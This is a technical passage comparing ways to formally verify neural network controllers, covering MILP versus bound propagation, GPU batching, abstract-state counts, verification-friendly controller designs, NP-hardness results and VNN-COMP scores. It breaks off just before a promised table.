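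Twelve of the 18 solver calls come from the treatment of the equations of motion, which does not affect whether the network analysis is exact. If all calls took equally long, replacing those 12 with interval arithmetic would cut the solver time by two-thirds. The gap in graph size per minute would then shrink from about 13-fold to between four- and fivefold. The saving would be smaller if the calls containing the network were much slower than the others.

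A fairer test would run both analyses on the same network and the same list of regions. The GitHub user phate09 published the code for both methods in the *SafeDRL* repository, so this test is possible in principle. The repository's front page explains how to run MOSAIC's pendulum analysis but has only a heading for the 2022 method.

### Batches of regions on a GPU

Graphics processors (GPUs) have changed the comparison since 2022. Bound propagation suits GPUs because they are fast at applying the same operation to many pieces of data at once. Every region passes through the same layers with the same weights, and only the input bounds differ, so a verifier can put thousands of regions in one batch.

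Control problems provide such batches because abstract states at the same time step don't depend on one another. MOSAIC's pendulum run created more than 20,000 states per step on average, but the published algorithm takes them from a queue one at a time.

On small networks, a GPU may spend much of its time waiting for the CPU to select the next operation. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called Scepter. Much of the CPU's work depends only on the network's architecture, such as which neurons connect to which. Scepter does this work once and generates a program that contains only the remaining numerical work. The verifier can then run this program on any number of regions, and on a retrained network with the same architecture.

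In exact arithmetic, Scepter computes the same bounds as the general method, so its extra speed does not come from looser bounds. For linear bounds, Singh and colleagues compared it with auto_LiRPA, a widely used library for bound propagation. The GPU typically sent data back to the CPU 281 times per batch with auto_LiRPA and not at all with Scepter. Scepter also reduced the GPU's idle time by a factor of 14.

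The speed-up was greatest on small networks:

| Neurons in the network | Scepter's average speed-up over auto_LiRPA |
|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 8.5 times |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 2.9 times |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 1.95 times |

This is promising for controllers, which usually have far fewer than 10,000 neurons. On CPUs the average gain across all these sizes was about twofold, so the advantage depends heavily on a GPU.

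One test compared Scepter with auto_LiRPA on a neural controller for a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. The verifier had 25 seconds to prove each of 80 stability properties, and it used the same linear bounds and the same procedure for splitting the input region with both systems. It settled all 80 properties with Scepter, each within 19 seconds, and 12 with auto_LiRPA. Scepter processed a median of 6.27 million regions per second, and its throughput was on average 5.4 times that of auto_LiRPA.

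Zhou and colleagues' experiments with Clip-and-Verify imply similar rates. On their benchmark of stability problems, alpha-beta-CROWN handled about 1.2 million cases per second without clipping and about 63,000 per second with complete clipping, which gives tighter bounds. The slower rate is still more than 1,000 times MOSAIC's 53 states per second.

Higher throughput doesn't always lead to many more proofs. In a second test on safety certificates for nine control systems, Singh and colleagues' verifier settled 33 of 36 problems with Scepter and 32 with auto_LiRPA. Scepter was 3.4 times as fast on the problems that both settled, but most of the problems were easy enough for either system to finish within the 100-second limit.

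At 6.27 million regions per second, bounding the network over 160,000 regions would take about 0.03 seconds. If the verifier had to examine 100 pieces of every region, it would still take less than three seconds. MOSAIC's whole run took 50 minutes, but on a desktop PC, not an Nvidia A100 data-centre GPU.

The two rates also measure different amounts of work. In the quadrotor test, the verifier only had to decide whether a property held in each region. For each abstract state, MOSAIC must also find successors, compare the state with earlier regions and add it to the probabilistic model. If these additional tasks took 5 of MOSAIC's 19 milliseconds per state, eliminating the network analysis time would speed MOSAIC up by less than a factor of four. To benefit fully from a GPU, MOSAIC would have to speed up the additional tasks as well.

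### Running MILP in parallel

The simplest way to parallelise the MILP method is to give each processor core a different abstract state. The solver problems are independent, so the number of states processed per second should grow almost in proportion to the number of cores until memory becomes the limit. Closing a 13-fold gap this way would take about 13 times as many cores, if MOSAIC stayed on the original machine.

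Speeding up a single MILP is harder. Most solvers handle linear programs with the simplex method, which takes many small steps that each depend on the one before, so it is poorly suited to a GPU. Newer GPU solvers use first-order methods, which approach the solution through repeated matrix multiplications and can work on many linear programs at once.

*Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP* (2026) applies this to strong branching, in which a solver tries out several splits before choosing one. Each trial requires solving linear programs that are independent of one another. On a GPU, a round of trials ran 12 to 489 times faster than with the simplex method on several CPU threads. Going from 32 to 64 threads hardly sped up the CPU version, partly because the machine had only 56 physical cores. Strong branching is only one stage of solving a MILP, so the whole solver speeds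 up by less.

Other researchers batch the branches of the main search. *B$^3$-PWL* (2026) describes a solver for piecewise-linear problems in which the CPU selects a group of unsolved branches, the GPU solves their linear programs together, and the CPU uses the results to discard branches or split them further. In *A GPU-accelerated Nonlinear Branch-and-Bound Framework for Sparse Linear Models* (2026), the largest problem tested was a statistical model with 100,000 variables. On that problem, the GPU processed over 25 times as many branches per second in batches of 100 as it did one at a time. A batch may include branches that a one-at-a-time search would have discarded before processing them, but the speedup far outweighed this extra work.

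Results for general MILPs are more modest. *PaNGEA* (2026) combines the ordinary search with a second process that generates extra branches. Solving both sets of branches in one batch instead of one after the other raised the rate from 2,065 to 3,376 solver steps per second, and the solver discarded about 16% more branches as a result. It still finished the linear program for only 12.1% of the branches in the main search before running out of time, compared with 9.8% without the combined batch.

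First-order methods for linear programs keep a multiplier for each constraint, like the β in Clip-and-Verify and GCP-CROWN. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, even before the program is solved to optimality, as long as every variable has known limits and the multipliers for inequalities are nonnegative. A verifier could therefore check the bound partway through and stop if it settles the question. A MILP solver that works this way does much the same thing as bound propagation with branching.

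These projects batch subproblems of a single large MILP, while verifying a controller produces thousands of small MILPs. A network with 128 hidden neurons is too small to use a GPU fully, so the verifier would have to batch problems from many abstract states. They should be easy to batch, because they share weights and differ only in the region and the bounds on the neurons. No one has measured how fast this would be for a neural network controller.

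If batching made the 2022 method 25 times as fast, it would build about 100 states per second, roughly twice as many as MOSAIC did in 2020. Scepter's measured rate for bounding regions is about 60,000 times higher than that, although each region involves less work. GPUs may therefore widen the gap in time per state, even if they make MILP fast enough for problems that once took hours. The practical benefit of these speedups is limited, because with three possible actions at every step, a 1,000-fold speedup allows only about six more steps.

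## How many abstract states each approach needs

Defenders of MILP can concede that it is slow on each abstract state and still argue that it finishes a proof sooner, because precise answers leave fewer states to analyse. The argument has four premises:

1. On any given region, exact bounds on the network are at least as tight as those from a network abstraction.
2. With tighter bounds, the verifier splits fewer regions.
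3. Tighter bounds also give smaller successors, which need fewer splits at the next time step.
4. The savings from fewer splits outweigh the extra time per state.

Exact bounds are tighter by definition. How many regions they save depends on the controller and on the shapes the verifier uses.

### Splitting near a decision boundary

A controller's decision boundary is the set of states where it switches from one action to another. A region that straddles the boundary contains states with different actions, so even an exact verifier has to divide it or follow both actions. A verifier with loose bounds also splits regions that lie close to the boundary but entirely on one side of it.

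Suppose that two state variables, x and y, lie between 0 and 1, and that a controller brakes where x < y and accelerates where x > y. The boundary is the diagonal of a square. Over a box with sides of length w, the true range of x − y is c − w to c + w, where c is its value at the centre. A loose verifier might compute a range twice as wide, from c − 2w to c + 2w. If both verifiers quarter every undecided box until they reach a minimum size, they end up with these numbers of boxes:

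| Side of the smallest boxes | Exact bounds: all boxes | Exact bounds: undecided | Loose bounds: all boxes | Loose bounds: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 22 | 8 | 46 | 22 |
| 1/32 | 94 | 32 | 250 | 94 |
| 1/1,024 | 3,070 | 1,024 | 9,148 | 3,070 |

Exact bounds reduce the number of abstract states by a factor that approaches three but never exceeds it. Halving the minimum box size roughly doubles the number of states for both approaches, and neither verifier ever resolves the boxes on the diagonal. The reduction factor depends on how loose the bounds are. Linear bounds on a ReLU network become exact once a box is small enough that no neuron is unstable over it, so their disadvantage should shrink with box size.

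The shape of the pieces matters far more in this example. An exact verifier that can cut along the diagonal needs two pieces instead of 3,070 boxes.

### Successors that touch more boundaries

Loose bounds on the next state can also increase the number of regions. In the earlier example, where the next state is x − f(x), bounding x and f(x) separately gave a range of −1.5 to 1, while a MILP containing both gave −1 to 0.5. If the controller switches actions at every multiple of 0.5, the wider range covers five action zones and the narrower one covers three. With two such variables, the counts rise to 25 and 9 zones.

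The MILP's advantage here comes from linking both terms to the same x, not from exactness, and linear bounds can do this too. With suitable lines for the two neurons, they give

x − f(x) ≤ x − x + 0.25x + 0.25 = 0.25x + 0.25 ≤ 0.5

x − f(x) ≥ x − (0.5x + 0.5) = 0.5x − 0.5 ≥ −1

This is the same range as the MILP's, without any binary variables.

For controllers that pick from a list of actions, loose bounds on the network do not necessarily enlarge successors. MOSAIC, for example, computes successors only from pieces with a single known action. Loose bounds lead to more pieces, but the extra pieces are smaller and so have tighter successors. The third premise therefore applies mainly to controllers that output a force and to verifiers that leave actions undecided.

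### The break-even point

In the pendulum experiments, MOSAIC processed at least 13 times as many states per minute as the MILP method. At those rates, the MILP method would finish first only if it needed less than a thirteenth as many states as MOSAIC.

If exact bounds reduced the number of pieces by a factor of about 1.53 at each of six steps, the savings would compound to a factor of about 13. Full compounding is unlikely, because a region that the loose verifier has already cut into small pieces needs fewer cuts at the next step.

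MOSAIC built almost ten times as many states for its pendulum as the MILP method did, but this is only weak evidence in favor of MILP because the controllers, horizons and rules for when to stop splitting all differed. MOSAIC kept splitting until each piece had a single action, while the MILP method accepted probability ranges up to 0.5 wide. A less demanding stopping rule reduces the number of states whether or not the bounds are exact.

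### Boxes, octagons and merging

Bacci and Parker tested how three other choices affect the number of states: the shape of the regions, the widest range of probabilities allowed for any action, and whether the verifier merged regions. They used MILP throughout, so none of the differences come from the precision of the network analysis.

On the bouncing ball, they allowed a range of 0.1. These are the results over 20 steps for the larger set of starting states, where the ball's initial velocity lies between −1 and 1:

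| Shape | Merging | States | Upper limit on failure probability | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | Yes | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Octagons | Yes | 6,273 | 0 | 33 |
| Boxes | No | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Octagons | No | 16,837 | 0 | 111 |

Without merging, octagons needed 28% fewer states than boxes but took about 70% longer per state, so the whole run was slower. However, octagons were more precise. With merging, they proved the ball safe in 33 minutes, while boxes without merging failed to do so in 91 minutes.

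The starting states also matter. When the initial velocity was between −0.1 and 0, boxes proved safety in one minute with 411 abstract states, and octagons did so in two minutes with 484.

Merging a smaller region into a larger one saves work because the verifier analyses the larger region once and reuses the result. This is still sound, but the smaller region is given the larger one's upper bound on the probability of failure. With boxes, a few large regions absorbed most of the others and eventually overlapped the unsafe set. The verifier did not split them because the controller behaved similarly throughout each one. Exact bounds on the network cannot fix this, since the problem is where the regions lead.

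### The permitted spread of probabilities

The cruise-control experiments covered seven steps, with two actions and a starting gap of 3 to 10 metres between the cars. Besides boxes and octagons, Bacci and Parker tried a template fitted to the controller. Each cell in the table gives the number of states, the upper limit on the probability of failure, and the running time:

| Widest range allowed | Merging | Boxes | Octagons | Fitted template |
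|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Yes | 3,776; 0.62; 29 min | 3,063; 0.12; 30 min | 4,045; 0.53; 34 min |
| 0.5 | No | 8,395; 0.17; 64 min | 5,895; 0.12; 52 min | 6,178; 0.16; 48 min |
| 0.33 | Yes | 10,702; 0.084; 85 min | 6,394; 0.078; 60 min | 9,234; 0.47; 70 min |
| 0.33 | No | 24,184; 0.040; 176 min | 16,899; 0.031; 152 min | 14,626; 0.038; 113 min |

The number of states varies almost eightfold, even though every run used exact bounds on the network's scores. Octagons gave or tied for the lowest limit in every row and always needed fewer states than boxes. Merging halved the running time for boxes with a range of 0.33 but raised the limit from 0.040 to 0.084. For octagons with a range of 0.5, it saved 22 minutes and left the limit at 0.12.

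These results also allow a rough estimate of how many more states loose bounds would require. Suppose a network abstraction computed probability ranges 0.17 wider than MILP's. To get its ranges down to 0.5, it would have to split regions until MILP's ranges were down to 0.33. For boxes without merging, this would take 24,184 states instead of 8,395, or 2.9 times as many. Wider ranges would not affect the successors, because the verifier computes a successor for every action anyway.

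A 2.9-fold increase is much smaller than the 13-fold difference in speed, and also smaller than the four- to fivefold difference that might remain if both methods used interval arithmetic for the equations of motion. On these figures, the abstraction would still finish first. However, the error of 0.17 is an assumption, and the speeds come from the pendulum, not from cruise control.

### Fitting the template to the controller

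Bacci and Parker built the fitted template by sampling the part of the state space where they expected the car to operate, then choosing slopes close to the decision boundary's. The verifier could then cut nearly parallel to the boundary, as in the diagonal example. In one region of the cruise-control state space, Bacci needed 450 boxes or 334 octagons, but only 25 pieces with the fitted template.

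This 18-fold reduction relative to boxes did not hold for the whole proof. Without merging and with a range of 0.33, the fitted template needed 14,626 states, only 40% fewer than boxes. One likely reason is that a template cannot reduce the number of actions, so the regions still multiply at every step.

With merging, the fitted template gave limits of 0.53 and 0.47, compared with 0.12 and 0.078 for octagons. Bacci and Parker suggest that the template's large pieces cause the higher limits. A large piece easily absorbs the smaller regions around it, and if it touches the unsafe set, its high limit applies to all of them.

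They concluded that the template improved neither time nor precision on this problem. It did save time in their tests, but only when the verifier did not merge regions. Without merging, and with a range of 0.33, it finished in 113 minutes, compared with 152 for octagons and 176 for boxes, and its limit of 0.038 was slightly better than the boxes' 0.040.

Slanted faces help most when the decision boundary is nearly straight. Bacci also divided up a bell-shaped function, which has no preferred direction. With a permitted range of 0.3, this took 121 boxes or 111 octagons. Reducing the range to 0.1 raised the number of octagons to 573, so the required precision mattered much more than the choice between boxes and octagons.

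### Controllers with one action per cell

Engineers who can retrain a controller can instead design it to need fewer regions or simpler analysis. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) divides the state space into a grid of boxes, or cells. During training, the network receives the limits of the current cell instead of the exact state, so it chooses the same action everywhere in that cell. A verifier can therefore find a cell's action by running the network once, without MILP or a network abstraction.

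The verifier still has to follow the successors, which rarely line up with the grid. In an example by Jin and colleagues, a car has to climb out of a valley. Its position is between 0 and 0.2 and its velocity between 0 and 0.02. After one step, its position is between 0.11 and 0.39 and its velocity between 0.015 and 0.025. This successor overlaps four cells, and the verifier continues from the whole of each, although together they cover almost six times the successor's area.

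The number of states therefore varied widely between tasks:

| Task | States visited | Time (seconds) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1,100 | 2 | Angle stays within 90 degrees |
| Car in a valley | 1.3 million | 1,154 | Car reaches its goal |
| Pole on a cart | 10 million (the maximum allowed) | 14,869 | Incomplete |
| Four cars in a line | 10 million (the maximum allowed) | 21,562 | Incomplete |

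On the cart-pole problem, the verifier handled about 670 states per second on a 32-core workstation, compared with MOSAIC's 53 on a desktop PC. It still ran out of states before completing the proof. Making each network query trivial is not enough if the grid produces too many regions.

Larger cells reduce the number of possible regions but can make the controller worse. With the finest grids, Jin and colleagues obtained rewards comparable to those from ordinary training. Coarser grids lowered the reward for the car in the valley and the pole on a cart, while the pendulum controller performed about equally well at all three resolutions.

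Smaller cells can reduce the number of states. In a further test on the pole and cart, making the cells ten times narrower in one variable cut the number from 510,000 to 350,000. Smaller cells fit the successors more closely, but Jin and colleagues also retrained the controller for each grid, which may explain part of the difference. Both versions kept the pole's angle within 0.22 radians, but neither could be proved to stay within the original limit of about 0.21.

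Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) still use controllers of this kind in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. Their networks can be converted exactly into Boolean circuits, and they note that coarse inputs often reduce performance only slightly. Their verifier cuts each successor along the cell boundaries instead of rounding it up to whole cells. This avoids the extra area, but a successor that crosses several cells still becomes several regions. To limit the number of regions, the verifier can merge pieces that fall in the same cell.

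Having a separate action for each cell also makes the controller easier to repair. When a proof fails, Kresse and colleagues work backwards from the failure to find cells where a different action would avoid it, then change the circuit only in those cells. They used this method to repair unsafe controllers for cruise control, docking and driving.

### Controllers with one linear rule per cell

A cell can be larger if the action may vary within it. In 2023, Tian, Zhi and colleagues, in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, gave each cell a linear rule. For two state variables, the rule has the form

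action = b + c1·x1 + c2·x2

The network takes the cell's limits as input and outputs b, c1 and c2, which are the same for every state in the cell. After training, the verifier extracts one rule per cell and no longer uses the network.

Tian and colleagues started with a single cell and refined the grid until the controller reached a set reward. Linear rules needed far fewer cells than constant actions:

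| Task | State variables | Cells with linear rules | Cells with constant actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark B1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Benchmark B2 | 2 | 4 | 100 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 16 | 254 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 1 | 412 |

They compared verification times with Polar and Verisig 2.0, two tools that over-approximate ordinary neural controllers. In the most extreme case, their method took 3.29 seconds, Verisig 2.0 took 1,443 seconds on one processor core (438 times as long), and Polar took 157 seconds. On the quadrotor, their method computed 15 steps in about 18 minutes, while the other tools completed only two steps in two hours.

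Rewards and resistance to sensor noise were comparable to those of ordinary networks, but training took 6% to 30% longer on the four tasks in the table.

These speed-ups were measured between different controllers, not between different ways of verifying the same one. Where one cell was enough, as on the quadrotor, the final controller was a single linear function, so the task did not need a neural network's flexibility. A task that requires sharp changes in behaviour may need many more cells, and the verifier has to split any region that spans more than one cell. Tian and colleagues did not compare their method with MILP.

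### Networks with built-in bounds

A controller can also have a structure that makes its outputs easy to bound over any box, without a fixed grid. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, build a network as the difference of two parts, g and h, neither of which can decrease when an input increases. They ensure this by allowing only non-negative weights and non-decreasing activation functions. Over a box with lowest corner p and highest corner q, the output then lies between

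g(p) − h(q) and g(q) − h(p)

Computing these bounds takes two runs of the network. How tight they are depends on how the network divides its function between g and h. For the running example f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between −1 and 1, using the two neurons as g and h gives a range of −0.5 to 1, the same as interval arithmetic. But f never decreases, so setting g = f and h = 0 gives the exact range, 0 to 0.5.

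If a function rises and then falls, no such division gives exact bounds. Fingerhut and colleagues use a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Its range is 1 wide, but the bounds must be at least 2 wide because its rise and fall add up to 2. Splitting the input region at the peak removes this error.

Fingerhut and colleagues penalize wide bounds during training. On a model of connected water tanks, a small penalty narrowed the bounds from 1.88 times the width of the sampled range to match that width. Accuracy, measured by R² (where 1 is a perfect fit), fell from 0.9999 to 0.9998. A penalty 100 times larger reduced R² to 0.865. Compared with ordinary networks, the new structure lowered the average R² by at most 0.011.

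The method worked best on deep networks. With eight layers, its bounds were 5.1% wider than linear bounds with optimised slopes, but computing them was 20,600 times faster. With two layers, its bounds were almost six times as wide as the sampled range, while zonotope bounds on an ordinary network were 1.08 times as wide. These wide bounds are a drawback for control, where networks are often shallow. Fingerhut and colleagues tested function fitting and models of physical systems, not controllers, so they did not measure how many abstract states the method would save in a safety proof.

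### Training with the verifier's bounds

An ordinary network can also become easier to verify if its training rewards tight bounds. Li and colleagues describe a form of this "certified training" that keeps a list of regions covering the state space. It uses the verifier's bounds on these regions as the training objective and replaces some regions with smaller ones during training. For a quadrotor, the resulting model was five times faster to verify than one trained on individual states that violated the required property.

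*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes similar training for controllers and models of physical systems. Over 1,000 random starting sets, certified training gave much tighter reachable sets, with only slightly worse prediction or tracking. In the continuous-time models, splitting on the orientation angles still reduced the share of trajectories whose computed sets became infinitely large, from 42% to 24%.

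Certified training weakens the argument that MILP needs fewer regions, because it narrows the gap between fast and exact bounds. Salman and colleagues found that this gap was small for an image classifier trained with linear bounds. If the same holds for controllers, exact bounds would save few regions on a controller trained this way, and the faster method would usually finish first.

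## How solving time grows with the network and its inputs

Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases an exact verifier has to consider. In the worst case, MILP and bound propagation with splitting both take exponential time, even though each step of bound propagation takes little computation. For a real controller, solving time depends heavily on the number of inputs.

### The reduction from 3-SAT

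*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". Deciding whether some input violates a property is in NP, because a proposed input can be checked by running the network on it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP.

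The proof turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each offering three conditions of which at least one must hold, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. A network with one hidden layer can express this as follows:

1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
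2. Each clause becomes a neuron. The example clause becomes ReLU(b − a − c). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 only if A is false, B is true and C is false, which is the one combination that breaks the clause.
3. The first output is 1 minus the sum of the clause neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds.
4. Each input x gets two more neurons, which compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1). This is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output adds up these values.

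Without step 4, setting every input to 0.5 would satisfy every clause. The verifier then has to decide whether any input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. Such an input exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

Encoding a 3-SAT formula with v variables and c clauses takes only c + 2v hidden neurons, so the network is quick to build. A verifier that always finished in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time and prove that P = NP, which is still an open question.

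This applies to every complete verifier for ReLU networks, including those that combine fast bounds with splitting. A single pass of interval or linear bounds takes polynomial time, but only because it may leave the query undecided.

### Worst cases and typical cases

NP-hardness limits how well any algorithm can scale on its worst inputs. It doesn't show that a trained controller is one of those inputs, or that a problem of any particular size can't be solved in practice.

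VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, includes a test with 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas of 2 to 100 variables. Half of the formulas have a solution. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, four tools gave correct results for all 100, with a limit of about 100 seconds per network. Another tool, NNV, found solutions to all 50 solvable formulas but could not prove any of the other 50 unsolvable.

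*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) concludes that slightly randomising a network's parameters does not remove the difficulty of exact verification, so hard networks need not have finely tuned weights. But a trained controller is not a worst-case network with noise added, so this result is weak evidence about how hard typical controllers are to verify.

Katz and colleagues found that, in practice, solving time grew very quickly with simple encodings that split every ReLU into two cases. Earlier dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, for example with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues' algorithm delayed splitting and was able to ignore many of the ReLUs altogether.

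Xu and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that, if P ≠ NP, no exact MILP encoding can use fewer binary variables for the layers before the last. P ≠ NP alone does not seem to imply this, because halving the number of binary variables would still leave an exponential number of cases.

### Counting the pieces of a small controller

The 3-SAT construction needs a separate input for every variable, but many controllers have only two to six. With so few inputs, most combinations of on and off neurons cannot occur.

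In a network with two inputs, each neuron in the first hidden layer switches along a straight line in the plane. Sixty-four lines cut the plane into at most 1 + 64 + 2,016 = 2,081 pieces. Within each piece, the second layer's neurons also switch along straight lines, so 64 of them can cut it into at most 2,081 smaller pieces. Two layers therefore give at most 2,081² pieces, or about 4.3 million. The table shows the same calculation for other networks with 64 neurons per layer:

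| Hidden layers | Most pieces, 2 inputs | Most pieces, 4 inputs | All on/off combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,081 | 679,121 | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| 2 | 4.3 million | 461 billion | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| 3 | 9.0 billion | 3.1 × 10^17 | 6.3 × 10^57 |

These limits apply to the whole input space, but a small abstract state may overlap only a few pieces. Bacci and Parker's 2022 pendulum network has two inputs and two such layers, so a MILP over one of its regions has far fewer than 2^128 feasible cases to distinguish.

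Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n neurons has on the order of n^(h·d) linear pieces. A program can go through them all, so verification takes time polynomial in the network's width when the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed.

Depth can still cause exponential growth. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Each further application of the function to its own output doubles the number of peaks, so a network with one input and ten layers of two neurons each can produce 512 peaks. Froese and colleagues proved that verification remains NP-hard even with a single input if the number of layers can grow.

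### Lower bounds after the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Froese and colleagues also showed that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis were true, no method could do much better than going through all the pieces. For a fixed number of layers, the running time would be at least roughly n to the power of a constant times d, where d is the number of inputs. The hypothesis held that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation with a machine-checked proof, which the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The September 2026 version of Froese and colleagues' paper predates both. Their lower bound is therefore unsupported, and a much faster method may exist.

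The refutations don't affect NP-hardness, because they don't provide a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT. They also don't directly provide a faster verifier. Translating a network query into 3-SAT means describing all the network's arithmetic with true-or-false variables, which can take far more variables than the network has neurons.

Froese and colleagues also studied whether the number of inputs, d, can be kept out of the exponent of the number of neurons, n, as in a running time of 2^d·n². With 1,000 neurons and five inputs, that formula gives 32 million steps, while n^d gives 10^15. They proved, without assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that a method that keeps d out of the exponent, even only for networks with one hidden layer, would also give a method of the same kind for finding groups of mutually connected points in a graph. Most researchers believe that no such method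 exists for the graph problem. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that they are right, so refuting the hypothesis removes one reason for the belief without disproving it.

### Growth with the number of neurons

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a solver that treats each ReLU as an either-or choice may have to solve exponentially many linear programs. If each linear program took a millisecond, the solver would need up to 17 minutes for 20 unstable neurons, 12 days for 30 and 35 years for 40.

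Good bounds settle most branches long before the verifier has split every neuron. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded how alpha-beta-CROWN split neurons on five image classifiers. The search trees had between 163 and 2,535 nodes, depending on the network, whereas a complete tree over just 11 neurons has 4,095.

Ren and colleagues also found that bounds usually improve with each further split along a branch, so their method splits several neurons at once and then searches for the point at which the bound first proves the property, skipping many of the cases in between. This reduced average times by 17% to 30%, but the number of cases still grows exponentially.

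The effect of network width varies widely between tasks. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers to be easy to verify, in a standard and a wider version, and ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 images for each. These are the shares of images still undecided after 1,000 seconds:

| Task and largest change per pixel | Standard network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 2/255 | 6.58% | 14.33% |
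| CIFAR-10 photographs, 8/255 | 1.34% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet photographs, 1/255 | 2.36% | 4.01% |

The wider network more than doubled the timeouts in one task and made no difference in another. The number of unstable neurons matters more than the total number of neurons. One of the competition's benchmarks uses a program called ReluSplitter to increase the number of unstable neurons in a network without changing the function it computes. Alpha-beta-CROWN still answered all 120 queries in that benchmark, but the tool Bright answered only 82.

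### Growth with the number of inputs

Input splitting has a different weakness. Dividing every input's range into ten gives 100 boxes for two inputs and a million for six. The next table assumes a verifier that processes a million boxes per second, close to the rate that Zhou and colleagues' experiments imply for alpha-beta-CROWN on controllers:

| Inputs | Boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.0001 seconds |
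| 4 | 10,000 | 0.01 seconds |
| 6 | 1 million | 1 second |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 12 days |
| 20 | 10^20 | 3 million years |

A real verifier needs fewer boxes because it splits only those it cannot settle, but the number can still multiply with each added input.

Extra neurons have a milder effect. Doubling the width of every hidden layer roughly quadruples the work per box, because most of the weights connect one hidden layer to the next. It does not by itself increase the number of boxes, which depends on how loose the bounds are and how much margin the property leaves. If the error in the bounds is at most five times the width of a box and the property holds with a margin of 0.5, boxes of width 0.1 are small enough, however many neurons the network has. Extra depth can increase the number of boxes, as in the function with 512 peaks, because bounds on a rapidly changing function stay loose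 until the boxes are very small.

Input splitting suits a pendulum controller but not one that reads a camera image, because even a 32 × 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 inputs. The verifier PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

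Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by describing images with fewer numbers. In the competition's LinearizeNN benchmark, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. A second network generates the images from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two values that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier analyses both networks together, so the controller effectively has four inputs, although the two networks have 203,000 parameters in total. In 2026, nine tools answered all 60 queries. The proofs cover only images the generator can produce, and a real camera might record others.

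The MetaRoom benchmark, which tests object recognition by indoor robots, takes the opposite approach. The camera moves or turns in only one direction, but the verifier receives a separate range for each of 5,376 pixel values. The resulting box includes many images that no camera movement could produce. The benchmark keeps the box manageable by allowing only tiny movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

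### Results of the verification competition

VNN-COMP gives every tool hardware of equal cost and the same time limit for each query. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool receives 100. Speed earns no extra points, so the scores show how many queries each tool can settle within the limits.

These are the main-track scores of the tools that came in the top six in either year. The maximum was 1,600 in 2025 and 2,400 in 2026:

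| Tool | Main techniques | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,567 | 2,344 |
| Vibecheck | Linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, MILP, branch and bound | – | 2,279 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,228 | 1,814 |
| NeuralSAT | Logical search with network abstraction | 1,430 | 1,726 |
| NNV | Star sets | 796 | 1,150 |
| CORA | Zonotopes, input and neuron splitting | 987 | 1,056 |
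| nnenum | Star sets | 740 | 489 |

In both years, the organisers concluded that the best tools combined linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU. In 2026 alpha-beta-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track queries. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came a close second in its first year.

No entrant in either year described MILP as its main method, but several used it as a component. Alpha-beta-CROWN uses MILP on smaller networks and gets the constants for the encoding from linear bounds, and Bright can pass difficult cases to a MILP solver. The results therefore do not directly measure how a pure MILP verifier would have done. On the 500-neuron digit classifier that Liao and colleagues tested, a full MILP verified as many images as alpha-beta-CROWN, though it had a longer time limit.

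The control and image benchmarks differ sharply in their number of inputs. The last three columns show how many queries each of the top three tools answered correctly in 2026:

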